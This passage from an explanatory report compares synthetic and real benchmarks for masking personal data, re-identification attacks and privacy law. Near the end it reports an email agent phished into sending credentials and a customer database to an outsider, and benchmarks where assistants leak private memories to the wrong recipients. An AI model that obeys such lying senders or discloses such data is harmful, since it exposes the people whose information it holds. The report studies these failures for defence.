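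Faker, which filled both the clean and messy sets, produces city names such as Salaston and Kellieborough. The detectors almost never recognised these names because no such places exist, whereas a real customer is more likely to live in a city that appeared in the model's training data. Since both sets contain false cities, they alone do not explain why recall fell between the sets, but they probably made both figures too low. The messy examples are also synthetic, so the test covers only the kinds of mess that Zafar and Nowaczyk thought to imitate.

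Acharya and Shrestha trained two open models, T5-small and the much larger Mistral 7B, to mask text from the synthetic Ai4Privacy dataset. They then tried both on real conversations through a bot on the chat platform Discord, where a small group of users sent live messages.

| Model | Accuracy on synthetic test | Accuracy on Discord | Time per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 0.972 | 0.788 | 1.5 seconds |
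| Mistral 7B | 0.985 | 0.876 | 15.6 seconds |

The error rate rose about eightfold for each model. Acharya and Shrestha attribute the increase to slang, irregular grammar and other noise that the training data lacked. Mistral performed better, perhaps because it was trained on more informal web text, but it took 15 seconds, which is too slow for live chat.

This is the most direct evidence that synthetic scores can be far too high, but it is limited. The paper does not report how many messages the users sent or how anyone decided which masks were correct. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because it normally counts every harmless word left unmasked as correct. A drop to 0.788 could mean that T5 missed many identifiers, masked many harmless words, or both.

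A much larger body of real text shows the damage false alarms can do. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) studied 115,620 messages from 1,000 online tutoring sessions, which the tutoring company had already masked with a customised version of Presidio. Of the 4,648 messages that contained a mask, 65% had at least one wrong mask. In one case, a pupil had apparently divided 9351 by 7, and the tool had replaced the decimals in the answer with a label for a US driver's licence. More than 99% of the messages with driver's licence labels had this kind of mistake.

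Presidio also missed identifiers. The researchers found 201 messages with unmasked private information, including 159 with names. Capitalization and punctuation affected whether the tool detected a name. In reconstructed examples, it found the name in "hey Olivia" but missed it in "hey olivia", and it found "Alex" only when a comma followed.

Logs also contain many harmless numbers, such as port numbers, file sizes and error codes, which a tool may mistake for identifiers. A synthetic test will not reveal these mistakes unless its designers include harmless numbers that look like identifiers.

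Real chat also contains far fewer identifiers than most test sets, which lowers precision even if the tool behaves the same way. After correction, the tutoring sessions had 1,995 identifiers, or one for every 58 messages. Suppose a tool finds 90% of identifiers and makes one false alarm per 100 texts. Its precision would be 99.6% on a synthetic set with three identifiers per text, but about 61% on the tutoring messages.

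Zhou and colleagues turned the corrected sessions into a benchmark, MathEd-PII, by replacing the masks with surrogates. The company's rules barred it from sharing the unmasked text, so a language model inferred from context what each mask had hidden. Researchers checked a sample of its decisions and refined its instructions, but the answer key for these real conversations is still partly a reconstruction.

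On this benchmark, a standard version of Presidio had a precision of 0.25, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.38. It wrongly flagged 3,386 pieces of text as dates. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had about the same recall, but a precision of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.82.

Nearly all the improvement that Zhou and colleagues report came from replacing Presidio with a large language model, although they credit prompts that explain the mathematical setting. Gemini's F1 was 0.818 with a plain prompt, 0.796 with one that warned it about mathematics, and 0.821 with one that also marked which messages were mathematical. The comparison with Presidio may favour large language models somewhat, since one of them helped to write the answer key.

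### When synthetic tests are too harsh

Synthetic items can also make a system look worse than it is. In *VisualLeakBench*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that can read images would copy out private information. They generated 500 pictures of sticky notes with passwords, birth dates and similar details, and asked each model to read the note aloud for a user who claimed to have written it. They repeated the test with a system prompt (a standing instruction from the operator) that told the model to protect such data. Finally, they ran both versions on 25 real screenshots of emails, forms, ID cards and chats.

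| Model | Leaks on synthetic images, without → with the instruction | Leaks on real images, without → with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | 60.6% → 60.6% | 50% → 0% |
| Claude 4 | 74.4% → 2.2% | 44% → 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% → 0% | 24% → 0% |
| Grok-4 | 20.4% → 0% | 16% → 0% |

The instruction made no difference to Gemini-3 Flash on the synthetic images but stopped every leak on the real ones. It also cut leaks from 89.6% to zero when Wang and colleagues gave the model the same kind of information as plain text. The failure therefore seems to depend on the sticky-note design, and a company that saw only the synthetic result would have rejected a safeguard that might have worked on its own documents.

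The real sample is small, however. One request to Gemini failed, which left 24 images. When a test finds no leaks in n items, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Wang and colleagues use is:

upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For 24 images, this gives an upper limit of 13.8% on the true leak rate. The instruction still clearly helped, since half of the images had leaked without it. The test is also strict, because it counts reading a note back to the user as a leak even if the user wrote it and nobody new receives the information.

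Sample credentials could cause a similar problem for masking tools. Manuals and code examples are full of passwords and keys that protect nothing, and a tool that ignores them avoids many false alarms. But if a benchmark's generator produces a password like `abc123` and the answer key labels it a secret, the tool loses recall for ignoring it. The IP address 203.0.113.24 in the analyst's log could cause the same problem, because internet standards reserve that range for documentation. Brynjólfsson and colleagues removed many such values from RedactionBench, but they did not measure how much the values had distorted scores.

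### The case for synthetic data

Synthetic data, unlike real logs, can be labelled without human judgement. When a program inserts a name into a template, the name's exact position is already known. Zafar and Nowaczyk obtained all 2,680 of their labels this way. Labels are less reliable when a language model writes them along with the text. Acharya and Shrestha searched the Ai4Privacy data with simple patterns and found 1,150 identifiers that the answer key had left unmasked, including 558 email addresses. Their search could find only values with a fixed format, so the key probably misses names as well.

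Generators can also supply types of identifier that real text rarely contains. The 1,000 tutoring sessions had only two phone numbers, two driver's licence numbers and two IP addresses, and no bank account or passport numbers. With two examples, a single miss reduces recall from 100% to 50%. A generator can produce a thousand passport numbers in a few seconds, enough to reveal a weakness that might otherwise appear only after a leak.

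The strongest argument for synthetic test items is that they expose nobody. For *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used several language models to write 1.4 million medical, legal, financial and personal records with 55 million labelled details. To check that the people were fictitious, they had a Google research agent look up 100 of the profiles on the web. It suggested matches for 18, but the details did not fit on closer inspection. GPT-5 with web search then checked about 1,000 more profiles and found no real person.

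In a blind test, seven annotators judged 113 of 128 Privasis records natural and coherent, compared with 111 of 128 human-written texts. But a text that seems natural can still be easier to mask than a real one. Kim and colleagues also report that their records have a more varied vocabulary than comparable human-written collections, such as hospital notes and emails from the energy company Enron. This variety is useful for training, but it makes the records less like real text, which tends to repeat itself.

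Privasis leaves out much of what makes real text difficult. Kim and colleagues discarded records shorter than 64 words, while the average tutoring message has fewer than seven tokens. Only about 0.6% of the records concern system administration, the category closest to an analyst's logs. A small model Kim and colleagues trained on the data completely masked 72.5% of the ordinary test records, compared with 70% for GPT-5, but the test records came from the same generator as the training data.

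Synthetic tests seem better at ranking tools than at predicting their error rates. Mistral beat T5 on both the synthetic test and the Discord test, and the three detectors in *Mind the Gap* ranked in the same order on messy text. Shen and colleagues found almost the same ranking on real biographies as on synthetic ones. But on the Discord test, Mistral made about eight times as many errors as its synthetic score implied. Rankings can also change between kinds of document, as they did for the two small models on RedactionBench's logs.

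A company could estimate the error rate directly, without publishing anything, by reading a random sample of its own masked logs. By the formula above, staff would need to read about 380 logs without finding a leak to put the upper limit at 1%.

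## Identifying people from masked text

A masking tool can find every identifier it looks for and still leave a text that points to one person. Suppose a chain of veterinary clinics runs a help desk, and a tool masks the names in one of its notes:

> [NAME], 61, a vet from Eastmere, could not log in on Tuesday. A colleague, [NAME], had the same problem.

The tool masked both names in the note, so its recall on names is 100%. But Eastmere, an invented town of 9,000 people, has only four vets, and only one of them is 61, so town, job and age are enough to identify that person.

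| What the reader knows | People who match | Chance of picking the right one |
|---|---|---|
| The town | 9,000 | 1 in 9,000 |
| The town and the job | 4 | 1 in 4 |
| The town, the job and the age | 1 | Certain |

The usual measure of this danger is k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares its indirect identifiers with at least k − 1 other records. A reader who knows those identifiers then has at most a 1/k chance of picking the right person. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao et al., 2026) cites a UK standard for health data that sets k at 5. Masking the vet's age would leave four candidates, one fewer than that standard requires. Replacing "Eastmere" with the name of the region might leave dozens, but the help desk might then not know which clinic's network to check.

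Recall does not capture this because it gives every identifier the same weight. Suppose a text states a person's sex and full date of birth, and a tool masks only one of them. Its recall is 50% either way, but about 165 million Americans match if the sex stays visible, compared with about 11,000 if the date of birth does. A few more details could single out one of those 11,000.

### Counting the people who match

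RAT-Bench replaces recall with an estimate of how easily someone could identify the person. The test has five steps.

1. **Draw a profile.** The team takes a record from a US census survey and picks five of nine indirect identifiers: state, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. It keeps the record only if those five would identify the person with a probability above 0.9. It then adds one invented direct identifier, such as a phone number or an email address.
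2. **Write a text.** GPT-4.1 turns the profile into a medical consultation, a chatbot conversation or a meeting transcript. "Easy" texts state the identifiers in standard form, and "hard" ones use slang, odd formatting or partial values. "Implicit" texts contain only indirect identifiers and only hint at them.
3. **Mask it.** A masking tool processes the text.
4. **Attack it.** GPT-4.1 reads the masked text and guesses each identifier.
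5. **Compute the risk.** If the model recovers the direct identifier, the risk is 1. Otherwise, a statistical model takes the indirect identifiers it guessed correctly and estimates the probability that someone could use them to pick the right person out of the whole US population.

A record counts as re-identified if its risk exceeds 0.2, meaning that fewer than five people match it. By this rule, a reader who learned only that the caller was a vet in Eastmere would already have re-identified her, since the risk would be 1/4.

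The team ran 12 tools on 100 profiles at each difficulty level. The table shows the share of records re-identified for seven of the tools.

| Tool | Easy | Hard | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure (Microsoft's commercial service) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's masking prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
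| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Anthropic's masking prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| GLiNER | 67% | 71% | 28% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

On the easy texts, the tools usually removed the direct identifier, and most of the remaining risk came from indirect ones. Many of these tools would therefore have scored well on a benchmark that labelled only direct identifiers. On the hard texts, Presidio and Scrubadub often missed the direct identifier. Azure had the lowest average risk on both easy and hard texts, partly because it removed a lot of harmless text.

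The tools made little difference to the implicit texts. With 100 records, the margin of error on the unmasked figure of 32% is about 9 points either way, and the results for most of the tools fall within that range. A hint such as a remark about a school reunion contains no name or number for a tool to find.

Krčo and colleagues also tested a method that repeatedly uses a model's guesses to decide what to rewrite. When the method had the benchmark's own list of 15 identifier types, it reduced re-identification to 2% on easy texts and 18% on hard ones. With a random five of the 15 types, the re-identification rates were 44% and 64%, and with the general list that Presidio uses, they were 56% and 84%. The method's protection depends on the list it is given, and a company's own documents do not come with a list of everything that might identify someone.

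The language of the text matters too. On easy texts, the re-identification rate after masking with Presidio was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while GPT-4.1 and Azure each performed about equally well in all three languages.

Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, extended the benchmark to Malaysia. They used census records from 2000 to create an artificial population with similar statistics, and added local identifiers such as pension and tax numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the transcripts in Malaysian English and Malay and carried out the attack. The two language-model tools in the table use Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

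| Tool | English, easy | English, hard | English, implicit | Malay, easy | Malay, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100% | 91% | 35% | 100% | 96% |
| Haiku with Anthropic's prompt | 21% | 24% | 7% | 20% | 37% |
| Haiku with a list of 20 identifier types | 21% | 31% | 1% | 8% | 37% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 18% | 59% | 18% | 42% | 83% |
| Presidio | 40% | 50% | 2% | 52% | 28% |
| Scrubadub | 64% | 72% | 11% | 68% | 61% |

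Privacy Filter had the lowest risk of any tool on easy English texts, but a much higher risk when the identifiers took unusual forms. Someone who tested it only on standard formats would have chosen it over Haiku. Its F1 of 0.96 on synthetic data, which uses familiar formats, would have made the same mistake more likely.

Presidio removed much of the harmless text in Malay, so its 28% on hard Malay texts is not the good result it appears to be. Chew and colleagues also measured BLEU, which compares the wording of the masked text with the original and gives 1 for an exact copy. Because of these removals, Presidio scored 0.17 in Malay, against 0.92 for Haiku with Anthropic's prompt.

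Masking worked far better on the implicit texts than in the US version. This may be because the team rewrote 61 of the 100 English transcripts by hand. In the first drafts, the attacker could identify only 5% of people even without masking, so the team added stronger clues, which raised the figure to 35%. If the new clues mentioned local places or institutions, the tools could have recognised and masked them, but the paper does not test this explanation.

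### Learning more about someone from a masked record

An attacker often already knows something about a person and wants to learn more. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah et al., 2025) describes an attacker who knows that a woman called Alice recently lost her job and how she spends her free time. If one record in a masked medical dataset fits these facts, it may also reveal her drug use or mental illness.

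The team tested this in two stages. In the linking stage, the attacker received three facts from a person's original record, reworded so that matching exact phrases would not be enough. A search program then picked the masked record that best fitted them. In the scoring stage, a language model compared that masked record with the person's original record, fact by fact, to measure how much the attacker could learn.

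The team applied this to patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and to conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. After Azure masked the text, the attacker picked the right record 79% of the time for MedQA and 82% for WildChat. In both cases, 74% of the original information remained available.

The attack recovered 74% after Azure's masking and about 85% without any masking, so Azure reduced the total by only about 11 percentage points. The unmasked figure is below 100% because the attack sometimes picked the wrong record and the scoring was imperfect. However, the patients in exam questions are invented and usually have no names, so a tool that looks for names has very little to mask. The same result on real conversations is stronger evidence.

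The 74% is a share of facts, not of people the attacker identified. These facts include symptoms and test results that a medical dataset has to keep to be useful. A model answered 69% of the exam questions correctly from the unmasked patient descriptions, 67% from the masked ones and 44% with no description. The masked descriptions stayed almost as useful because masking left nearly all the medical facts in place.

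Xin and colleagues also tried replacing the records with synthetic ones generated under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the output. The attacker recovered at most 10% of the information in the MedQA records. But the model's accuracy on the exam questions fell to about 42%, slightly worse than with no patient description, so the synthetic records protected people mainly by losing the information that made the originals useful.

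### Searching the web

In the tests above, the attacker has only the masked text and perhaps a few facts, but a model that can search the web can also look for the person. For *AgentDoxx*, researchers wrote 822 synthetic interviews about people's work, each based on a real person who had discussed their career publicly on Reddit and linked to a page about themselves. They removed all personal names from the interviews but kept details such as the person's profession and projects. Because they knew who each interview was about, they could check every guess.

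The five strongest of 15 model configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Two of these five used models that anyone can download, so a commercial provider's restrictions would not prevent such attacks. Three downloadable models also identified 15% to 28% of the people without search, from what they had learned in training.

For six of the configurations, guesses marked as high-confidence were right 89% to 97% of the time. An attacker could therefore keep only those guesses and have a shorter, mostly correct list. The remaining errors can also do harm, because they link people to words that aren't theirs.

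The team then tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one of 12 configurations had identified. The accuracies in the table are averages over all 12 configurations, some of which are weak.

| Defence | Text changed | Average accuracy of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond removing names | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then rewording | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Masking phrases that a trained model marks as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% |
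| False details in place of true ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After Presidio processed the text, at least one configuration still identified 85.3% of the people. The tool had little left to mask, because people were identifiable from ordinary wording, such as a job combined with a project and a period of years.

Surrogates worked better, but at least one attacker could still identify 99 of the 143 interviews (69%). Some models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview and treated them as transcription errors. If the interviews are published for the study of people's careers, false details about those careers also defeat that purpose.

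The trained model in the table may be a more practical approach. The researchers trained this small model on records of earlier attacks to recognize phrases that had led to a correct identification. Masking those phrases reduced accuracy almost as much as false details did. The model may work less well on other kinds of text, since it learned from interviews built in the same way as those in the test.

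### Private facts without fixed borders

All these results depend on information that no single name or number contains. Brown and colleagues explained in 2022 why this is normal in written language. In their example, Alice texts her friend Bob about her divorce. A tool could delete her messages, but Bob's question to her about custody of the children would still reveal the divorce, even though it never uses the word. Bob also mentions the divorce later to another friend, Charlie, in a conversation without Alice.

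Brown and colleagues conclude that private information is "context dependent, not identifiable, and not discrete". They accept that masking works for values with a fixed format, such as a social security number written in digits, but even these can be spelled out in words. They propose training language models only on text that people wrote for the public.

They thought the classifiers of 2022 could not recognise that a question about custody implies a divorce. A current language model can do so easily, so this part of their argument is outdated. But a better model does not help if the tool reads one document at a time and the secret is spread over several. Bob's message to Charlie, for example, may be in another file or on another company's server.

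*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) scores private information as facts rather than words. It uses 514 texts written by people, mostly emails from Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State. The texts are broken into 8,053 statements, including some that a reader could only infer. For example, someone who mentions attending a meeting at a company may well work there. Each text's security policies, such as a rule against revealing investment terms, determine which statements are sensitive.

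After a tool has processed the text, GPT-4.1-mini judges which statements a reader could still infer. The benchmark has two scores:

security = sensitive statements removed / all sensitive statements

utility = other statements kept / all other statements

If an email supports four sensitive statements and ten others, a tool that removes three of the sensitive statements and two of the others has a security of 75% and a utility of 80%. The table gives results for five of the combinations Jeon and colleagues tested.

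| Method and model | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, GPT-5 | 38.9% | 80.2% |
| Masking, Qwen3-4B | 51.6% | 72.8% |
| Rewriting once, Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 68.6% |
| Rewriting twice, GPT-5 | 77.1% | 45.6% |
| Rewriting twice, GPT-5-mini | 80.9% | 37.6% |

Across 11 models, masking removed 36% to 52% of the sensitive statements, and one of the smallest models removed the most. This suggests that the method limits the result more than the model does. Rewriting removed more, but the version with the best security lost nearly two thirds of the harmless information. The judge may have been trained on the Enron emails and used memorized details that a tool had removed, which would make security look too low. When tested on texts with the evidence removed, it made this kind of error on only 2.6% of statements.

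In another experiment, Jeon and colleagues gave a small model each text a few sentences at a time. Security fell from 64.1% to 55.2%, because the model processed earlier sentences without the later ones that made them sensitive. Utility rose from 52.6% to 60.9%, so the model was also removing less overall. A tool that masks a live chat message by message would have the same problem.

*Contrastive Privacy* (Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine, 2026) tested four standard masking tools on 1,841 Enron emails that mention Ken Lay, the company's former chairman. The test used a language model to check whether the masked emails were still closer in meaning to unmasked emails about Lay than to masked ones. All four tools failed. The worst case for three of them involved an email that still contained Lay's name, while the worst case for Google's tool involved emails without the name but with facts that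 pointed to him. Closeness in meaning does not prove that a stranger could name Lay, and a famous executive is easier to recognise than most employees.

### Do these tests exaggerate the risk?

Attackers may know more in these tests than they would in real life. Xin and colleagues gave their attacker three facts from the record it was looking for. After masking with Azure, the attacker picked the right MedQA record 82% of the time when given the last three facts in the record, which are often test results that only a doctor would know. The rate was 62% with the first three facts, typically age, sex and main complaint, which a neighbour or colleague could plausibly know. The attacker also benefited from knowing that the person was in the dataset.

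RAT-Bench gives its attacker a different advantage by assuming, in its risk score, that someone who knows a person's state, occupation and date of birth can find everyone who matches. No public register lists all of this for every American. The score measures how few people fit the description, and an attacker would still have to find them. AgentDoxx doesn't make this assumption, because its attacker has to give a name.

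Another objection is that a model may guess correctly from population averages. Most US residents were born in the country, so a model that always guesses "born in the US" will usually be right, even if masking has removed every clue. Such guesses normally add little to the risk because they exclude few people, but they matter in borderline cases. If six people match the clues in a text, the risk is 1/6, or 0.17. A lucky guess about the person's sex might halve the number of matches and raise the risk to 0.33, which counts as re-identification.

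RAT-Bench also ignores wrong guesses. If the model gets four identifiers right and one wrong, the benchmark calculates the risk from the four correct ones. A real attacker would not know which one was wrong, and might search for someone who does not exist.

The Malaysian transcripts offer a rough check on how much guessing contributes. If the attacker could identify people from averages alone, it would have succeeded on far more than 5% of the unmasked first drafts. Guessing may explain a few percentage points of the RAT-Bench results, but not the 44% average on easy texts.

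The choice of people has a larger effect. Krčo and colleagues kept only nearly unique profiles and required their text generator to mention the identifying details. AgentDoxx used people with a public page about themselves and warns against reading its results as population estimates. In its test on 1,250 real interviews, 43 matches (3.4%) remained after several rounds of checking, compared with 47% to 48% for the best configurations on synthetic interviews.

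The two figures are not strictly comparable. The search for direct matches in the real interviews used only GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and nobody could confirm the matches because the dataset does not include identities. Still, a company should expect an attacker to identify some of the people in its masked files, though not half. A rate of 3.4% would mean 340 people in 10,000 records.

The tests understate the risk in some ways. RAT-Bench uses GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, without web search. Krčo and colleagues also tried GPT-5, but it often refused to guess, and an attacker can choose a model that does not refuse. On the 143 interviews in AgentDoxx, before further masking, GPT-4.1 Mini with web search identified 42% of the people and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified up to 95%. GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even when it was new, so progress over time explains only part of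 this difference. A masked file that is safe to publish today may not stay safe, and its owner cannot recall it after publication.

### How the law draws the line

One way to de-identify patient records under HIPAA is to remove every type of identifier on a fixed list. Like a benchmark's label policy, the list gives anyone a way to check a record. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a broader test. It treats data as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person, directly or indirectly, by means "reasonably likely" to be used. Whether someone can be identified depends on what other information is available, such as a staff page for the clinic in Eastmere, so perfect recall on a list of identifier types does not guarantee anonymity.

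The risk of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The risk may be insignificant, for example, because identification would take disproportionate time, cost or effort. A contract that forbids identification carries less weight than a law that does. Web search by language models makes it harder to claim that the effort is disproportionate, since the five strongest configurations in AgentDoxx took between 41 and 258 seconds on average.

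Data can also be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. In EDPS v SRB, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), such coded data is not necessarily personal data in every case and for every person. If the recipient cannot identify anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient.

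The SRB still had to tell people where their data might go, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data and can identify them. The ruling interprets a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data the same way.

A masked copy of the analyst's VPN log with numbered placeholders is therefore still personal data for the company, which can restore the names. It may not be personal data for the cloud provider, depending on whether the provider could reasonably work out who `[USER_ACCOUNT_1]` is from the remaining text. RAT-Bench and AgentDoxx are meant to test for this kind of identification, which masking recall doesn't measure.

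The rule may change. The European Commission has proposed adding a test to the GDPR that would consider only what each organisation can do. The National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor consider this narrower than the court's ruling. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for coded data. They still have to negotiate the final text.

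## What happens to identifiers that a deployed model can see

Masking cannot help with a task that needs the real value. An assistant that books a flight has to enter the passenger's name and passport number, and a program that blocks an attacker needs the attacker's IP address. Restoring the values afterwards, as MemPrivacy does, helps only if the model can do its task without seeing them. Otherwise the model receives the text unmasked, and the privacy of the person it concerns depends on the model limiting what it discloses and on the security of every company that handles the text.

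### One diagnosis and two messages

Suppose Ruth Calder has epilepsy, and an AI assistant that writes her emails has the diagnosis in its memory. She asks it to request an appointment with a neurologist, and then to ask her manager for Thursday morning off. The table uses the five items on Nissenbaum's list to describe what would happen if both messages mentioned the diagnosis.

| | Message to the neurologist | Message to the manager |
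|---|---|---|
| Person the information is about | Ruth | Ruth |
| Sender | Ruth, through the assistant | Ruth, through the assistant |
| Recipient | A doctor | Her employer |
| Type of information | A diagnosis | A diagnosis |
| Terms | In confidence, for treatment | For planning the week's work |
| Is it proper to mention epilepsy? | Yes | No |

The two messages differ only in their recipient and terms. A masking tool that treats diagnoses as private would remove "epilepsy" from both, so the neurologist could not judge how urgent the appointment was. If the tool left the word in both, the manager would learn the diagnosis.

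Knowing who will receive the information is not always enough to decide what a model should disclose. If Ruth wants to stop working night shifts for medical reasons, her employer needs some explanation, but people may disagree about whether "a medical condition" is enough. The answer key for a restraint test is therefore partly a matter of opinion, as it is for the contextual items in RedactionBench.

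Such a test also has to count both leaks and omissions. Suppose the assistant writes ten messages that need the diagnosis and ten that do not. If it always mentions epilepsy, it leaks the diagnosis ten times. If it never does, a benchmark that counted only leaks would give it a perfect score, even though ten of its messages would be no use to a doctor.

### From answering questions to taking actions

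*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConfAIde, an early benchmark based on contextual integrity. Its easiest questions ask how sensitive a type of information is. In its hardest tasks, a model writes up a meeting where a secret was discussed, and at least one of the readers should not learn it. GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of the cases where people would have withheld it, and ChatGPT did so in 57%. Both models are now outdated, and ConfAIde matters mainly for its method.

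*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison between a model's answers to questions about privacy and its actions. It expands each of 493 privacy norms into a short story, and then into a record of an agent at work. In Ruth's case, the question would be whether an assistant should tell a manager about an employee's epilepsy in a request for time off. The action test would show the model a record in which the agent has already opened the neurologist's letter, and have it write the email to the manager.

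Models that answered the questions well still leaked sensitive information when they acted. GPT-4 did so in 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. This is probably because the question draws the model's attention to privacy, while the action test draws it to writing an email. The percentages describe models from 2024, but the finding is still a reason to distrust any privacy test that consists only of questions.

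Web agents have more chances to leak, because they type into forms and search boxes before they finish a task. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested them with 246 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. Each task came with private details, some of them irrelevant to the task, and an agent failed if it used an irrelevant one. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama-3 and Claude models all sometimes failed, though better prompts reduced the leaks.

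In *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), the private information is already in the assistant's memory, as in Ruth's case. The benchmark has invented users, each with more than 100 personal details, and tasks that involve writing to different recipients. The same detail is necessary for some tasks and improper to share in others, so the researchers could count both improper disclosures and omissions of necessary details. In the worst case, a model improperly disclosed 69% of the details. Models that leaked fewer details often did so by leaving out facts that the task needed.

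A short test can miss much of what GPT-5 leaks. The model improperly disclosed 0.1% of the sensitive details over a single task. Over 40 tasks, the share it had disclosed at least once rose to 9.6%, and it reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. The model leaked different details on different runs of the same prompt, so one run without leaks is weak evidence that the next will have none.

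As with missed identifiers in a log, even when each error is unlikely, the chance of at least one grows with the number of opportunities. Ruth's manager could learn about her epilepsy from a single careless email, and discretion in later emails would not undo that.

Instructions to protect privacy did not solve the problem in *CIMemories*, where models tended to share everything or nothing instead of judging each case. A standing instruction did stop every leak on 25 real images in the screenshot test by Wang and colleagues, but a model could pass that test by refusing to copy out anything private. A blanket refusal would not work for Ruth's assistant, which has to give the diagnosis to the neurologist and keep it from the manager.

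The users in *CIMemories* are synthetic, and GPT-5 is more than a year old. Newer models may well leak less on the same tasks, but they also have access to more, since current assistants can read a mailbox, browse, and send messages without asking the user to approve each one.

### When the recipient lies

In Ruth's example, the assistant knows who will read each message. Many agents also accept email from strangers, who can lie about who they are. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarises a 2026 test by Itay Yashar, who works at the security company Varonis. Yashar built an email agent called Pinchy with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and gave it a Gmail inbox containing false credentials and customer records. He ran Pinchy on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and sent it four kinds of phishing attack.

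Two of the attacks relied on a plausible story. In one, an outsider pretended that a company system had failed and asked for access to a test server. Pinchy forwarded cloud keys, database passwords and login credentials to an external Gmail address. In the other, someone casually asked for an export of the customer database to use "from home", and Pinchy sent it. Pinchy detected the two attacks that were more technical, though Yashar gave it only partial credit for them.

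Four simulations with one agent are too few to estimate a leak rate, and another agent with stricter instructions might have refused. The test does show a weakness that no list of identifier types would fix, because Pinchy could still fail even if it recognized the password as sensitive. Some companies may even allow employees to send a colleague a password in an emergency, so Pinchy also had to doubt that the sender was a colleague.

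Masking could still have reduced the damage. If a separate program had replaced the credentials in the inbox with placeholders and restored them only for approved systems, Pinchy would have forwarded the placeholders instead. The customer export is harder to protect this way because employees need to send customer data to each other.

### Does skill at masking go with restraint?

No published study seems to have measured masking and restraint in the same models. Researchers usually test masking by giving a model a document and telling it to remove identifiers, and they test restraint by giving it a task and watching what it discloses. The two kinds of study use different models, and often different versions of the same model, so their results are hard to compare even informally.

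GPT-5.4 comes closest to having results on both finding private text and protecting it in use. It did fairly well on RedactionBench, and de Bourcy and colleagues found it reliable at spotting private text that a dataset's labels had missed. But it was also one of the two models behind the agent that emailed credentials to a stranger. tl;dr sec reports one result for the agent, not one for each model, so this is only anecdotal evidence about GPT-5.4. The incident fits the pattern in *PrivacyLens*, where models recognised a privacy norm and then broke it.

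There are reasons to expect some positive relation between the two scores. A model that does not recognise `LAB-SEQ-07` as an internal machine name will not mask it or deliberately withhold it. More capable models also tend to follow instructions better, which helps with both tasks. This alone would probably make the two scores rise together across models ranging from very small ones to the best commercial ones.

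A company usually chooses among a few models of similar ability, and among those models masking performance could be weakly related to restraint, or not related at all. In a masking task, the model is told to remove identifiers, with no recipient to consider and no competing goal. Restraint requires the model to use an identifier for one purpose and withhold it from another while completing another task. A company that picked an email agent by its masking recall would be selecting for the part of the job that *PrivacyLens* suggests models already do fairly well.

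### What masking prevents in training

A model cannot memorise a name that was never in its training data. If a company masks its logs before training, the model cannot memorise the masked identifiers from those logs, and this protection does not depend on how the model behaves later. Any identifiers that the masking tool missed stay in the training data, along with the rest of the text.

Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs*, measured what remains. They trained BERT and GPT-2, two small and old language models, on 928 hospital discharge summaries in which earlier researchers had replaced the real identifiers with surrogates. BERT learns by filling in words that the training program has hidden, 15% of them at a time. The researchers trained three versions of it:

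- one on the full text
- one on text in which an "X" replaced every direct identifier
- one on text with all identifiers present, but with a program that never chose an identifier as the hidden word

They then counted how often each version produced identifiers from the records. The first version produced more of them with each pass through the data. The second also produced more, though the increase was much smaller, because it could learn only the indirect identifiers that the "X" masking had left in place. Only the third stayed at roughly its original level. All three became similarly good at predicting hidden words in general, with accuracy rising from 0.57 to 0.72 over 64 passes.

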